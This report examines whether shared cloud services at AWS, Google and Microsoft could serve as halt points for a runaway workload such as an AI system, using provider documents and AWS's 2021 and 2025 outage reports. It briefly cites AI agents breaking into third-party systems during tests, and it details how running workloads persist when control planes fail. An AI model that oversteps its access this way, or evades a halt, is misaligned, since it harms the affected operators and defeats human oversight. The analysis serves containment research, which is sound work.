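# Hidden global dependencies in multi-region clouds, and whether they could be used to halt a workload

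## Cloud regions, global services and what it means to halt a workload

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest provider, and its main rivals are Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A workload is whatever a customer runs there, including the programs, their data and the servers underneath. It might be a payroll system or an AI model. Providers spread their data centers around the world, partly so that a customer can keep a second copy of a workload far from a fire or software fault that affects the first. But the copies still depend on a few shared services. When some of those services failed, as at AWS in December 2021 and October 2025, the failures affected customers well outside the region where they began.

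Engineers normally treat those common services as a reliability problem. They might also be a way to stop a workload on purpose.

### Regions, availability zones and partitions

A region is a group of data centers in one area, which the provider builds to fail independently of other regions. An availability zone is one or more data centers within a region that have their own power and networking. In September 2026, AWS's global infrastructure page listed 39 regions and 124 availability zones, with at least three zones in each region. The whitepaper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) puts the zones of a region up to about 100 km apart, which is far enough for a flood to miss some of them and close enough for data to pass between them in a few milliseconds.

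While planning AWS's second region, in Ireland, its engineers considered a single seamless network in which the storage service, S3, would have behaved as one worldwide store. According to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, they dropped the idea because errors could have spread from region to region and because they wanted each region to be able to stand in for another.

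AWS thinks most customers can manage within one region. Others run copies in several regions for reasons such as preparing for disasters or keeping servers near their users. AWS's *Sovereign failover* sorts these disasters into natural ones, technical ones (a shared power grid or network fails) and human ones, meaning politics and law. Running in several regions is expensive and difficult. Copies of data in distant regions can lag behind one another, so switching regions may lose some data, and a team has to rehearse the switch to know that it works.

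AWS groups its regions into partitions. Each partition has its own identity system, and credentials from one do not work in another. Most customers use the main commercial partition. China and US government agencies have their own, and AWS opened another, the European Sovereign Cloud, in 2026. To fail over between partitions, a customer has to build a duplicate of the workload in advance, with separate logins and custom tools to keep the data in sync.

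### Control planes and data planes

The most important distinction for stopping a workload is between the control plane and the data plane. The control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates, changes and deletes resources. The data plane is the part that does the service's everyday work.

When a customer requests a server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, gives the new server a network connection and a disk, generates its credentials, installs its firewall rules and sends the configuration to the systems that need it. The data plane then carries the server's network traffic and reads and writes its disk.

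If the system that launches servers breaks down, nobody can get a new server, but existing servers keep running. The physical machine each one runs on holds a local copy of everything it needs to route traffic, as AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains. It may miss an update, such as a new firewall rule, but whatever worked before the breakdown keeps working. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a server can even start again after a reboot without the control plane.

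A system is statically stable if it keeps working, without any change, after losing a dependency. AWS designs for static stability because control planes are more complex than data planes and so fail more often. Customers can design for it too. In AWS's example, a workload needs six servers spread over three availability zones. The customer runs nine, three per zone, which is 50% more than the workload needs. If a zone fails, the remaining six carry the load, and nobody has to launch new servers during the emergency.

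Static stability protects a workload against the loss of a dependency, whether the loss is accidental or deliberate. This makes it harder to stop a workload by removing something it depends on.

### What a running workload needs from shared services

The domain name system (DNS) turns names into network addresses. A program looks up the name of its database, gets an address and connects. Answering lookups is data-plane work, while changing the records is control-plane work. The trade publication BTW Media points out that DNS can therefore keep answering lookups from existing records while the system for changing them is down.

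Identity services control who may do what. When a program requests a stored file from AWS, it sends credentials, which the identity service (IAM, for Identity and Access Management) checks. Many programs use temporary credentials, which are access keys that expire after a set time. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives their lifetime as a few minutes to several hours. The program must renew them, because requests that use expired keys fail.

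Metadata is information about a server or an account. A program on an AWS server gets its temporary credentials from a metadata service, and AWS makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Account metadata includes who the customer is and what they may use. If account metadata is wrong, a service that is otherwise working can reject its own users.

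Quotas cap how much of a service a customer may use. A Google Cloud service that enforces a quota is supposed to check that the quota system allows an operation before carrying it out.

When a quota check cannot finish because the quota system does not answer, it can either fail open, letting requests through, or fail closed, refusing them. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* page, a service that cannot reach the checking system at all may choose either. The rule is stricter for the quota call itself. Google Cloud requires callers to fail open on several kinds of server error, and it may inject such errors deliberately so that nobody comes to rely on the quota system being up. The Coder Cafe, a newsletter by a Google engineer, describes failing open as choosing availability over control, and failing closed as the reverse. If a provider requires a check to fail open, cutting off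 that check is nearly useless as a way to halt a workload.

### Hidden global dependencies

Most AWS services run separately in each region. A global service is one that many regions share, often with a control plane in one region and a data plane in all of them. AWS's DNS and identity services work this way.

Other sharing is harder to spot. The AWS whitepaper describes "global single-Region operations", which are actions that a customer takes in one region but that rely on another. For example, every S3 bucket (a container in which customers keep files) must have a unique name within the commercial partition, so creating or deleting a bucket in any of the partition's regions involves a check with one particular region.

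A hidden global dependency is a shared service that workloads in several regions need, often without their owners knowing it. AWS documents the bucket check openly, so "hidden" here means unnoticed rather than secret. A running workload that already had its buckets could lose this check for a week without harm. Many hidden dependencies may be similar, in that losing them could make a recovery plan fail but would not stop a running workload.

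### Redundancy and the need to stop

If a customer runs copies of a workload in four regions so that no single failure can take it down, deliberately shutting down one region's copy won't stop it either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives the general rule that stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the other parts depend on it, or if someone can interrupt them as well. A service that all the regions share might meet the first condition, and if every copy needs it, someone might be able to stop them all through it.

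People ask whether AI workloads can be halted because models have begun to do damage in real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which Claude broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Each run involved a single instance that never tried to coordinate with others, so a halt across regions would have been irrelevant. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes a more relevant case from July 2026, when some 700 OpenAI agents under test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

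Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI runs across many computers and that there is "no single plug to pull". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes AI that stays inside data centers as relatively straightforward to shut down, and AI that has spread to personal computers as much harder. A workload in several regions of one cloud belongs to the easier group, since one company owns or runs all the machines. It is unclear whether using that company's shared services would halt the workload faster or more reliably than shutting it down region by region.

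### Halts and freezes

A halt means that running computation stops and does not restart by itself. Shutting servers down one at a time may not achieve this, because many customers use automatic scaling, which can launch replacements for servers that disappear.

In a freeze, running computation continues, but nobody can start, change or stop anything through the cloud's own controls. If the control plane for the server in the earlier example fails, the server keeps computing, but its owner cannot shut it down or launch another. Identity services can freeze too. AWS's *Appendix A* warns that when IAM's control plane fails, customers may be unable to create or change identities, while existing identities still pass their checks. Closing an account is also a control-plane action, so a control-plane failure could block an attempt to end a workload by closing its account.

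A freeze helps somewhat with containment because a frozen workload cannot rent more servers. But its existing servers keep running, and the freeze also prevents people from shutting them down in the usual way.

### Withdrawal and instruction

One of the two ways to try to halt a workload is withdrawal, which means taking away a shared service the workload needs. If a provider switched off the service that issues temporary credentials, for example, a program that saves its results to cloud storage would work until its current credentials expired, perhaps hours later, and then its requests would fail. A program that keeps everything on its own disk would carry on computing. Whether withdrawal succeeds therefore depends on how the workload's owner built it.

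In a halt by instruction, an operator stops a workload by giving an order through a shared service that still works. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that does this. As Axios describes it, an operator can halt a single request, one AI agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Although the agent loses access, this is a halt by instruction rather than by withdrawal, because the credential system still works for everyone else and refuses one party only because it was ordered to.

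Google's quota check illustrates the difference between withdrawing a system and issuing an instruction through it. If the quota system goes down, callers must let requests through, so withdrawing it would have no effect. If it is up and reports that a customer has exceeded the quota, the service refuses the request. An instruction could therefore work where withdrawal would not, although it would block new requests and might not stop a computation already under way.

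### Six conditions for a useful halt point

A shared service is worth considering as a halt point only if it does reasonably well on all of the following.

1. It reaches every region where the workload has a copy. An order that relies on one partition's identity system ends at the edge of that partition, and a copy with another provider is out of range altogether.

2. It stops running work. A service whose loss only prevents changes produces a freeze.

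3. It acts fast. OpenAI's new emergency procedure, as Axios reports it, has responders pause an agent's activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Waiting for credentials to expire could take several hours.

4. Someone can undo it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone. Access came back in stages and was complete by July 1, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the misuse at issue. Perez notes that most current rules on stopping AI say almost nothing about reopening.

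5. It spares others. Anthropic cut off all its users in June because it could not sort them by nationality. Shared cloud services raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, and this condition pulls against the first: the more regions a service reaches, the more bystanders depend on it.

6. Someone has the right to use it. Congressman Lieu's office, announcing a bill named the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, called for clear federal authority to shut down rogue AI models. By Perez's account Congress had enacted no such regime as of October 2026, and of forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping.

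## What providers document as depending on a single place

Of the three largest providers, AWS documents most clearly what it controls from one place. Most of this documentation is in the whitepaper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries*, which dates from November 2022 and had a minor revision in February 2023, although its copyright line is dated 2024. Newer AWS pages give the same locations and correct one detail about temporary credentials. Google and Microsoft describe identity systems that should survive the loss of any one region.

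### One identity control plane for all commercial regions

Every operation on AWS must pass a check by IAM, the identity service. Administrators set the rules for those checks through IAM's control plane. According to AWS's page on IAM resilience, all commercial regions share one control plane, in Northern Virginia (us-east-1). If an administrator in Tokyo removes a program's permission to read files stored there, the request goes to Virginia, where IAM records the change and then sends it to a data plane in each region.

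Each regional data plane is essentially a read-only copy of the rules. It checks requests from its own region and works independently of the others. AWS spreads it over at least three availability zones, with enough capacity that losing one zone should not affect customers.

A program's permissions can therefore be removed in one place, and IAM copies the change to every commercial region. But switching off the control plane would be counterproductive, because each region would keep applying the last rules it received, and a program that had access would keep it.

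### When regions lose contact with Northern Virginia

On the same page, AWS describes what should happen if a network failure cuts a region off from IAM's global endpoint, the address where it accepts requests. Long-term access keys keep working in the region indefinitely. Programs that use temporary credentials can get new ones for at least 24 hours from the regional endpoint of the Security Token Service (STS), which issues them. But administrators may be unable to add, change or remove identities and permissions, and changes they made shortly before the failure may not have taken effect.

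People may have more trouble than programs. Some users might still reach AWS's web console through a regional sign-in address, but those who use a physical security key may be unable to finish signing in.

The 24 hours are a minimum. AWS doesn't specify what happens afterwards, and credentials issued near the end of the period would still have some of their own lifetime left, so a workload could keep running for more than 24 hours. AWS also says that what customers can reach depends on the details of the failure, and that their credentials should keep working "in most situations".

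A dangerous program running at the time would keep its access, while its owner might lose the usual way of revoking it. But EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, has a control plane in each region, so someone who already held working credentials should still be able to shut servers down one region at a time.

The newer page describes STS, AWS's service for temporary credentials, differently from the whitepaper. In 2022, AWS's software tools sent requests for these credentials to Northern Virginia unless the customer changed a setting. AWS now answers requests to the global STS endpoint in the region where they start, if AWS enables that region by default. Requests to the global endpoint from opt-in regions, which customers have to switch on, still go to Northern Virginia. A program in an opt-in region that renews its credentials this way depends on Northern Virginia for its everyday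 work. This is the clearest case in AWS's documents where losing one distant region could eventually disrupt a running program, and it affects only customers who haven't followed AWS's advice to use regional endpoints.

### The rest of AWS's map

The table below follows AWS's whitepaper. "Northern Virginia" and "Oregon" are the regions that hold the control plane for the commercial partition.

| Shared service | Where its control plane is | What fails without it | What continues |
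|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (identity) | Northern Virginia | Creating or changing users, roles and permissions | Identity checks in every region, under existing rules |
| Organizations (manages groups of accounts) | Northern Virginia | Changing group-wide policies; creating or closing accounts through the service | Enforcement of existing policies |
| Account Management | Northern Virginia | Opening or closing accounts through the web console; editing contact details | Existing accounts, and permissions that refer to them |
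| Route 53 (DNS) | Northern Virginia | Changing DNS records or health-check settings | DNS answers, health checks and the failovers they trigger |
| CloudFront (delivers web content from nearby sites) | Northern Virginia | Changing settings; clearing stored copies of content | Serving content; automatic switching to a backup source |
| S3 bucket changes | Each region, with a dependency on Northern Virginia | Creating or deleting buckets; many changes to bucket settings | Reading and writing files |
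| Global Accelerator (routes users to a region) | Oregon | Changing how much traffic each region gets | Existing routes and health checks |
| Network Manager | Oregon | Changing wide-area networks centrally | The networks themselves |
| Application Recovery Controller | Oregon | Setting up or editing recovery switches | Flipping existing switches |

Nothing in the third column stops a running server. Customers nearly always lose only the ability to change something, so losing any of these control planes would produce a partial freeze.

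The freeze could affect more services than those in the table, because other services depend on them. When a customer creates a load balancer (a system that shares traffic among servers), AWS also creates DNS records for it, which requires Route 53's control plane in Northern Virginia. The same is true of many managed databases and of the control plane for AWS's managed Kubernetes service, which runs software packaged in containers. A company with servers only in Ireland and Singapore could therefore be unable to create a load balancer in either place while Route 53's control plane is down. AWS names 15 services with this dependency and warns that the list is incomplete. The internal names that AWS gives to individual servers are an exception, because each region manages them separately.

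For S3, the dependency covers creating and deleting buckets, as well as 24 operations on bucket settings, including changing who may use a bucket and blocking public access to it. An operator might well use these settings to cut a workload off from its files. If Virginia were unavailable, the operator might be unable to change them, while the workload would go on reading and writing as before.

Organizations has no data plane and works through other services, mainly IAM. A company can use it to set one policy that limits what all its accounts may do, for example by restricting them to certain regions. AWS explains in the whitepaper's appendix that regions keep enforcing existing policies when the Organizations control plane fails. A denial set before the failure would therefore hold, but an operator might not be able to set a new one during it.

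Credentials from one partition don't work in another, but a few connections cross partitions. Every account in GovCloud, the partition for US government customers, must have a linked account in the commercial partition. Opening a GovCloud account also relies on the Northern Virginia region, though opening an account in the China partition does not. Workloads in any partition can look up names in Route 53's public DNS, so a change to a public DNS record could affect a GovCloud workload that uses that name.

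AWS also offers some services, including their data planes, in only one region. These include its tools for cost reports and budgets, its online marketplace and parts of its video-calling service. An ordinary workload can keep running without the budgeting tools.

### A switch that does not depend on one region

The Application Recovery Controller shows that AWS can build a control with wide reach that doesn't rely on a single region. Customers configure it through Oregon, but its switches run on a group of systems in five regions. AWS's *Creating Disaster Recovery Mechanisms Using Amazon Route 53* describes how the switches work. An operator sends a command to any of the five endpoints, and it goes through as long as at least three of the five regions are working. The switch changes the status of a health check, Route 53 then changes its DNS answers, and traffic moves from one copy of the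 application to another.

The switch resembles a halt by instruction, but AWS designed it to keep applications available. It redirects visitors and leaves the servers running. In a standard setup with a primary copy and a backup, Route 53 sends traffic to the primary if both copies fail their health checks, so marking both as unhealthy wouldn't cut off visitors. Customers can also add safety rules, such as a limit on how many copies may be offline at once, and the controller rejects any change that would break them.

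A provider could presumably use the same architecture, with five regions and a majority vote, for a switch that stops servers, but AWS's documents don't describe such a switch.

### Why AWS chose single control planes

AWS says it placed the control plane for Route 53, its DNS service, in one region to prioritize strong consistency and durability. Strong consistency means that once a change has gone through, anyone who reads the record sees the new value. Durability means that the system doesn't lose a change it has accepted.

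Suppose Virginia and Ireland could each accept changes to the same DNS record. If the link between them broke, one administrator might point a name at server A while another pointed it at server B. When the link came back, the system would hold two contradictory records and need some way to choose between them. A single control plane avoids this conflict by putting all changes in one order, but nobody can change a record while it is down.

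AWS's service level agreement for Route 53 reflects the choice. AWS designed the data plane to meet a commitment of 100% availability and left the control plane out of the agreement.

S3 has this dependency because bucket names must be unique. If two customers on different continents request the same name at the same time, some system has to assign it to one of them.

Similar reasoning probably explains why IAM relies on a single region, since conflicting copies of its rules could be a security problem. If one region recorded that an employee had lost access and another recorded the employee's promotion to administrator, a system that merged the records badly might let the wrong person in. But other designs can avoid such conflicts without relying on a single region, and Google documents one.

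### AWS's advice on static stability

AWS therefore advises customers to prepare whatever they would need in an emergency, so that recovery requires no changes through a global control plane.

Its main example is an emergency administrator, which AWS calls a "break-glass" user. The customer creates the user in advance, attaches the necessary permissions, sets the password and access keys, and locks these credentials in a physical or digital vault. Creating the user or attaching its permissions during the emergency would require IAM's control plane. A security-conscious company could easily make the mistake of creating the user early but attaching the administrator's permissions only when someone needs them.

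The same principle applies to infrastructure. Customers should create load balancers, databases and storage buckets in the backup region beforehand, and let health checks redirect traffic instead of editing DNS records by hand. They should also save elsewhere a copy of any information the recovery plan needs that only a control plane can supply, such as the addresses of the five recovery endpoints. AWS lists creating or changing IAM roles during a failover as a common mistake, and says it usually happens by accident because nobody has tested the plan.

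Testing doesn't catch every such dependency, though. The Route 53 engineers compare a failover system to a backup generator. A generator that needs mains power to start will pass every test, because the mains are on, and then fail in a blackout. In the same way, a recovery plan can depend on Northern Virginia for years without anyone noticing.

Customers who follow this advice have removed many of the dependencies that a halt by withdrawal would exploit. But the advice also helps whoever has to halt a workload. An emergency shutdown plan that begins with creating a new administrator or editing an Organizations policy depends on Virginia being available. A plan that uses credentials from a vault to shut down servers through each region's own control plane should still work during an outage there.

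### Google: global resources without a home region

Google Cloud makes more of its resources global than AWS does. A customer's private network, with its routes and firewall rules, is a global resource that can span every region. DNS zones are global too. In its reliability guide, last reviewed in November 2024, Google Cloud states that global resources don't rely on infrastructure in any specific region.

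Google Cloud's identity service, like AWS's, keeps copies of the access rules in every region and checks requests against them there. Unlike AWS, when an administrator changes a rule, Google writes the change to several regions before reporting success, and the remaining regions catch up later. *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages*, a Google Cloud document, says the control plane can therefore survive the loss of one region. Google makes the same claim for Organization Policy, which sets limits across all of a company's projects, and says changes to it reach other regions within minutes.

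Google describes its other shared services product by product:

- The systems for billing and for switching services on and off should carry on from other regions.
- Cloud DNS processes each update in one region before copying it to the others, so the very latest updates could be unavailable after a regional failure.
- Cloud Identity, which manages user accounts, may serve older data until the region with the newest data comes back.

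Old data could delay a halt. If an administrator suspended an account moments before a region failed, another region might briefly treat the account as active. Google copies most account data to several regions when the data is written, so the risk looks small.

Even with this design, Google advises customers, much as AWS does, to build business-critical workloads that can recover without creating a server or updating an IAM permission.

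The most visible thing Google's services share is software. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* explains that all Google APIs (the interfaces through which programs use its services) run on a common platform called Service Infrastructure. Services that use the platform's admission check are supposed to call it whenever they receive a request. A single call can check the requester's identity and permissions, the customer's billing status, and whether Google has flagged anyone involved for abuse.

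That last check would suit a halt by instruction. If Google flagged a project for abuse, services in every region could presumably refuse the project's requests without other customers noticing. But a server that was already running and made no requests to those services would never trigger the check, so Google would have to stop the server another way.

Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* explains that services must fail open when the quota system is down because most customers stay well below their limits, so accepting everyone for a while carries little risk. When the quota system is up, a service's owner can set a special limit for one customer, who can lower it but not raise it. These limits apply to requests per minute, so a low one could starve a program that constantly calls Google's services but would barely affect one that computes on its own.

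Google acknowledges that a serious configuration error can turn a global resource into a single point of failure. If a company misconfigures a global load balancer in front of servers on three continents, for example, its application can become unreachable on all three. Google suggests keeping regional load balancers as a fallback.

### Microsoft: one writer for each part of the directory

Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, falls between the two. Microsoft splits the directory of users and permissions into parts, each with a primary copy that receives all changes. The primary sends each change to a second copy in a different data center before confirming it. Other copies, spread across distant data centers, handle all reads.

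In a March post for developers, Microsoft (2026) warned that changes do not take effect everywhere at once, so a program may get a "Not Found" error when it looks up a newly created account. A newly revoked permission could presumably stay in effect for a while for the same reason.

The trade publication Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Entra keeps at least 36 copies of each directory across 4 to 13 data centers, and confirms a change only after at least one copy outside the region has it. Microsoft also divides the service into independent cells, none of which carries more than 2% of the traffic. The cells limit the damage from accidents, but they would be poorly suited to deliberately halting one organization's workload, because switching off a cell could lock out every organization that relies on it.

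Microsoft also runs a backup authentication system that handles some traffic all the time and more when the main system has trouble. Anyone trying to stop a workload by withdrawing Entra would have to withdraw the backup too.

It is less certain how long administrators would be unable to make changes after losing a primary copy. Microsoft (2014) aimed for no interruption to sign-ins and directory reads, and about five minutes' interruption to changes, but it has rebuilt much of the system in the twelve years since.

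Azure's other controls could fail even while Entra keeps working. Customers create, change and delete Azure servers through a separate service, Azure Resource Manager, so an administrator who can sign in still needs that service to shut anything down.

### How the three designs compare

AWS, Google and Microsoft each keep several copies of their identity rules, so none documents a region whose loss should stop workloads everywhere. They differ in how soon administrators could change permissions after such a loss. If AWS lost IAM's control plane in Northern Virginia, administrators in all commercial regions might have to wait for it to return. Google's administrators should be able to carry on, and Microsoft's might have to wait a few minutes if Microsoft's old target still holds.

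As documented, AWS's concentration in Virginia makes a halt less dependable. It gives no extra control over running work, and a failure there could block orders to every commercial region. Google's approach is better suited to a halt by instruction, because the order could still go through after the loss of any one region.

### How far to trust the documents

Design documents are good evidence of what engineers intended. They are probably the best public evidence of where a control plane is located, since the provider knows where its systems are and has little reason to invent a weakness. They are weaker evidence of what will happen in a failure, because providers can't list dependencies they don't know about, and AWS notes in its whitepaper that the document creates no "commitments or assurances".

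Documents also go out of date. *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, an expert's guide published on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, in about November 2025, gives the same control-plane locations as the whitepaper. This is only limited evidence that the locations are still current, because the guide copies much of the whitepaper's wording, including the old statement that STS requests go to Virginia by default. The evidence for IAM is stronger because AWS maintains the IAM resilience page separately and has updated it to cover the STS change. AWS has changed other dependencies too, so any entry in the map may soon be out of date.

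Defects are even harder to predict from a design. Google's global systems can spread a mistake to every region, even if they don't depend on any particular one. In June 2025, the company's quota system copied a faulty policy around the world within seconds and crashed the software that checks requests in every region, according to Google's incident report, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. AWS's outages of December 2021 and October 2025 also differed in some ways from what its documents would lead a customer to expect.

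## Incident reports from AWS: December 2021 and October 2025

If AWS's design documents are right, a failure in Northern Virginia should prevent some kinds of change in every commercial region without interrupting workloads that are already running. Two long outages there tested this, on December 7, 2021 and October 19 and 20, 2025. The 2025 outage is the fairer test because the whitepaper that maps AWS's global services came out eleven months after the 2021 outage, so it could describe failures AWS had already seen.

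Most of the public evidence about both outages comes from AWS. It promises to publish a summary after any incident with broad and significant customer impact, for example when a large share of control-plane requests fail, and to keep it online for at least five years. By July 2026 it had published 18 of these summaries, at least 11 of them about Northern Virginia. AWS decides what goes in the summaries, and they cover its own services, not the programs that customers built on top. But they are detailed and often unflattering to AWS, and outsiders could hardly have worked out the same sequence of faults.

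### December 7, 2021: congestion between two networks

AWS runs two networks in the region. Customers' programs and most AWS services run on the main one. The internal network hosts systems that other services depend on, including monitoring, internal DNS, authorization and parts of EC2's control plane. Several networking devices connect the two, and AWS keeps these devices in separate places so that one accident can't break the link.

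According to AWS (2021), an automated task began adding capacity to a service on the main network at 7:30 AM Pacific time. This unexpectedly caused many programs on the internal network to open so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices connecting the two networks. Messages between the networks slowed down, requests failed, and the programs tried again, which added to the congestion. The programs were supposed to wait longer after each failed attempt, and AWS had tested that behavior, but a bug in code that had been in use for years kept them from waiting long enough.

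The congestion had also cut off the engineers' usual monitoring data, so they used logs to look for the fault. They noticed errors in internal DNS and moved the DNS traffic onto other paths. They finished by 9:28 AM, and the DNS errors stopped. Several services improved, but the congestion remained.

Over the next few hours the engineers moved the heaviest traffic onto dedicated devices, switched off some services that used the network heavily, and added capacity. Progress was slow, partly because the system they use to roll out changes also ran on the internal network. They also worked cautiously, since many customers' programs were still working and a hasty change might have broken them. The congestion had eased by 1:34 PM, and all the devices had recovered by 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after the surge began.

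Some everyday work stopped, or failed much of the time:

- API Gateway, which passes outside requests to customers' programs, returned errors and did not largely recover until 4:37 PM.
- Amazon Connect, a call-center service, failed to handle many calls and chats until 4:41 PM.
- EventBridge, which carries messages between programs, had errors in the morning and made no deliveries from 12:35 PM to 2:35 PM.
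- Private connections from customers' networks to S3 and DynamoDB (a database service) worked badly.
- STS was slow to issue temporary credentials to people who signed in through certain outside identity providers, so some sign-ins failed. It recovered fully at 4:28 PM.

Many kinds of change froze, completely or in part:

- From 7:33 AM, requests to launch EC2 servers, or to list existing ones, often failed or took too long. Launches recovered at 2:40 PM.
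- Customers could not change DNS records through Route 53 from 7:30 AM to 2:30 PM.
- Customers could not create managed databases or virtual desktops that needed a new server.
- Setting up a load balancer took longer, as did adding servers to an existing one.
- Customers had trouble signing in to the web console in the region until 2:22 PM and opening support cases until 2:25 PM.

The rest ran on:

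- EC2 servers that were already running.
- Existing load balancers.
- Answers to DNS lookups.
- Existing containers, as long as they didn't crash.
- S3 and DynamoDB, over ordinary connections.
- Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand.

This is close to the pattern in AWS's documents. The clearest match is Route 53, where customers could not change DNS records for seven hours, but lookups worked throughout.

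### How a freeze can turn into a stoppage

A freeze in one service can stop another, as happened with API Gateway. Its servers couldn't reach the internal network, and many had to be replaced. AWS normally replaces such servers automatically, but the automation needs EC2's control plane to launch new ones, and the control plane was failing. So API Gateway kept returning errors until EC2 began to recover, and for about three more hours while the automation worked through the backlog.

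Containers had the same weakness in a milder form. If one crashed during the outage, nothing could restart it. In principle, a long enough freeze would wear down any workload this way, as its parts failed and nobody could replace them. Seven hours is too short to do much damage to a workload with spare capacity. Halting a workload this way would be slow, and nobody could predict when it would finish.

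The stoppage at EventBridge was partly deliberate. At 12:35 PM, AWS's operators switched off its deliveries to reduce load on the congested devices, and they switched them back on two hours later. According to live AWS updates that the software company Gurobi copied onto its status page, the service kept accepting and queuing messages while deliveries were off. Clearing the queue took until 6:40 PM. The operators were therefore able to halt deliveries on command during a serious outage and later restore them, but the halt affected only one service and applied to every customer in the region.

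Shutting down servers in Northern Virginia would have been harder that morning. It would have required a list of the servers, and requests for such lists often failed. AWS doesn't report whether requests to stop a server succeeded.

### October 2025: an empty record for DynamoDB

The 2025 outage began with DynamoDB, which AWS has built many of its other services on. Programs find DynamoDB through a regional DNS name, which directs them to one of many load balancers. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and relies on software to update them when load balancers fail or AWS adds new ones.

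AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two parts of this software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers that should serve each name and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53. AWS runs three independent Enactors, each in its own availability zone, so that updates can continue if a zone fails.

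Because they worked independently, two Enactors could interfere with each other, which is what engineers call a race condition. It went as follows:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began applying it to one name after another. It ran into unusual delays and had to retry several names.
2. Meanwhile the Planner kept writing newer plans. A faster Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it to every name.
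3. The fast Enactor then started its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional name and put its old plan in place of the new one. It had made its check at the start and did not repeat it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which the regional name was now using. Every address disappeared from the record, and no Enactor could apply another plan until engineers stepped in.

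Starting at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, 2025, any program that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got no address and could not open a new connection.

The outage began when a mistaken instruction went through Route 53, a shared service in which AWS reports no fault. In that respect it resembled a halt by instruction more than a halt by withdrawal, although nobody intended it. The instruction took effect at once and made a major service unreachable across a whole region. It also affected every customer who used that service there, so it would fall far short of the condition that a halt should spare others.

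Engineers traced the fault to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 AM. By 1:15 AM, a temporary fix had reconnected some of AWS's internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the records at 2:25 AM. Computers cache DNS results temporarily, so some customers could not connect until 2:40 AM.

By the time AWS published its summary, it had switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, presumably because the same bug could have occurred elsewhere.

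### How the server leases expired

DynamoDB was unreachable for less than three hours, but the outage lasted almost twelve hours more, mostly because of problems with EC2.

EC2 runs customers' servers on physical machines that AWS calls droplets. A system called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each machine, which lapses unless the manager renews it by checking the machine's state every few minutes. EC2 uses the lease to keep its other systems up to date when, for example, a customer shuts down a server.

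The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM. Over the next two and a half hours, leases ran out across the region.

A machine without a lease kept running its existing servers, but EC2 could not place new ones on it. Any further change to the state of the existing servers also had to wait for a new lease.

That restriction is a problem for anyone who needs to halt a workload, because shutting down a server is a change of state. If an owner had sent a shutdown order at 3 AM to a server on a machine without a lease, the order would presumably have had to wait, in the worst case until nearly 5:30 AM. AWS doesn't describe such a case, but it does mention servers that stopped permanently during the outage, so some shutdowns evidently worked. Shutting servers down through each region's own control plane is still the best plan that AWS's documents support, but it may be unreliable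 in a region that has failed.

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew the leases on a huge number of machines at once. The work took so long that many attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, which made the delays worse. The system was fully busy but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this failure. Engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 AM they began limiting new requests and restarting selected hosts of the lease manager. The restarts emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every machine in the region had a lease again, and some launches started to succeed.

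### Late network settings and false alarms

A new server also needs network settings before it can communicate. The Network Manager, which sends out these settings, had a large backlog by 5:28 AM. From 6:21 AM the settings were seriously delayed, so customers could launch a server but it might have no working connection. The delays lasted until 10:36 AM.

These delays disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer. A separate system regularly tests each part of the service and takes unhealthy parts out of use. That morning, the testing system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Tests alternated between failing and passing, even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. After each failure, the testing system removed working capacity from DNS and later put it back.

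The constant changes overloaded the testing system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered another safety mechanism, automatic zone failover, which moved traffic away from entire availability zones. Customers whose remaining servers couldn't carry the load saw connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers ended the errors at 9:36 AM by turning the automatic failover off. They turned it on again at 2:09 PM.

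From 7:04 AM, the false alarms caused automation that was working properly to shut down some healthy servers that AWS uses to run Lambda. The expired leases had not caused servers to shut down. EC2 still had trouble launching replacements, so Lambda ran short of capacity, and AWS held back less urgent work until the late morning.

EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 PM. AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 PM, when its container services recovered. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that all services were working normally by 3:01 PM, with some still processing backlogs.

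### What stopped, froze and ran on in 2025

Everyday work that stopped or often failed, all of it in Northern Virginia:

- New connections to DynamoDB, until between 2:25 AM and 2:40 AM.
- Some Network Load Balancers, at times between 5:30 AM and 2:09 PM.
- Some runs of Lambda functions. Full recovery took until 2:15 PM.
- Calls and chats through Amazon Connect, for which callers got busy tones or silence, with full recovery at 1:20 PM.
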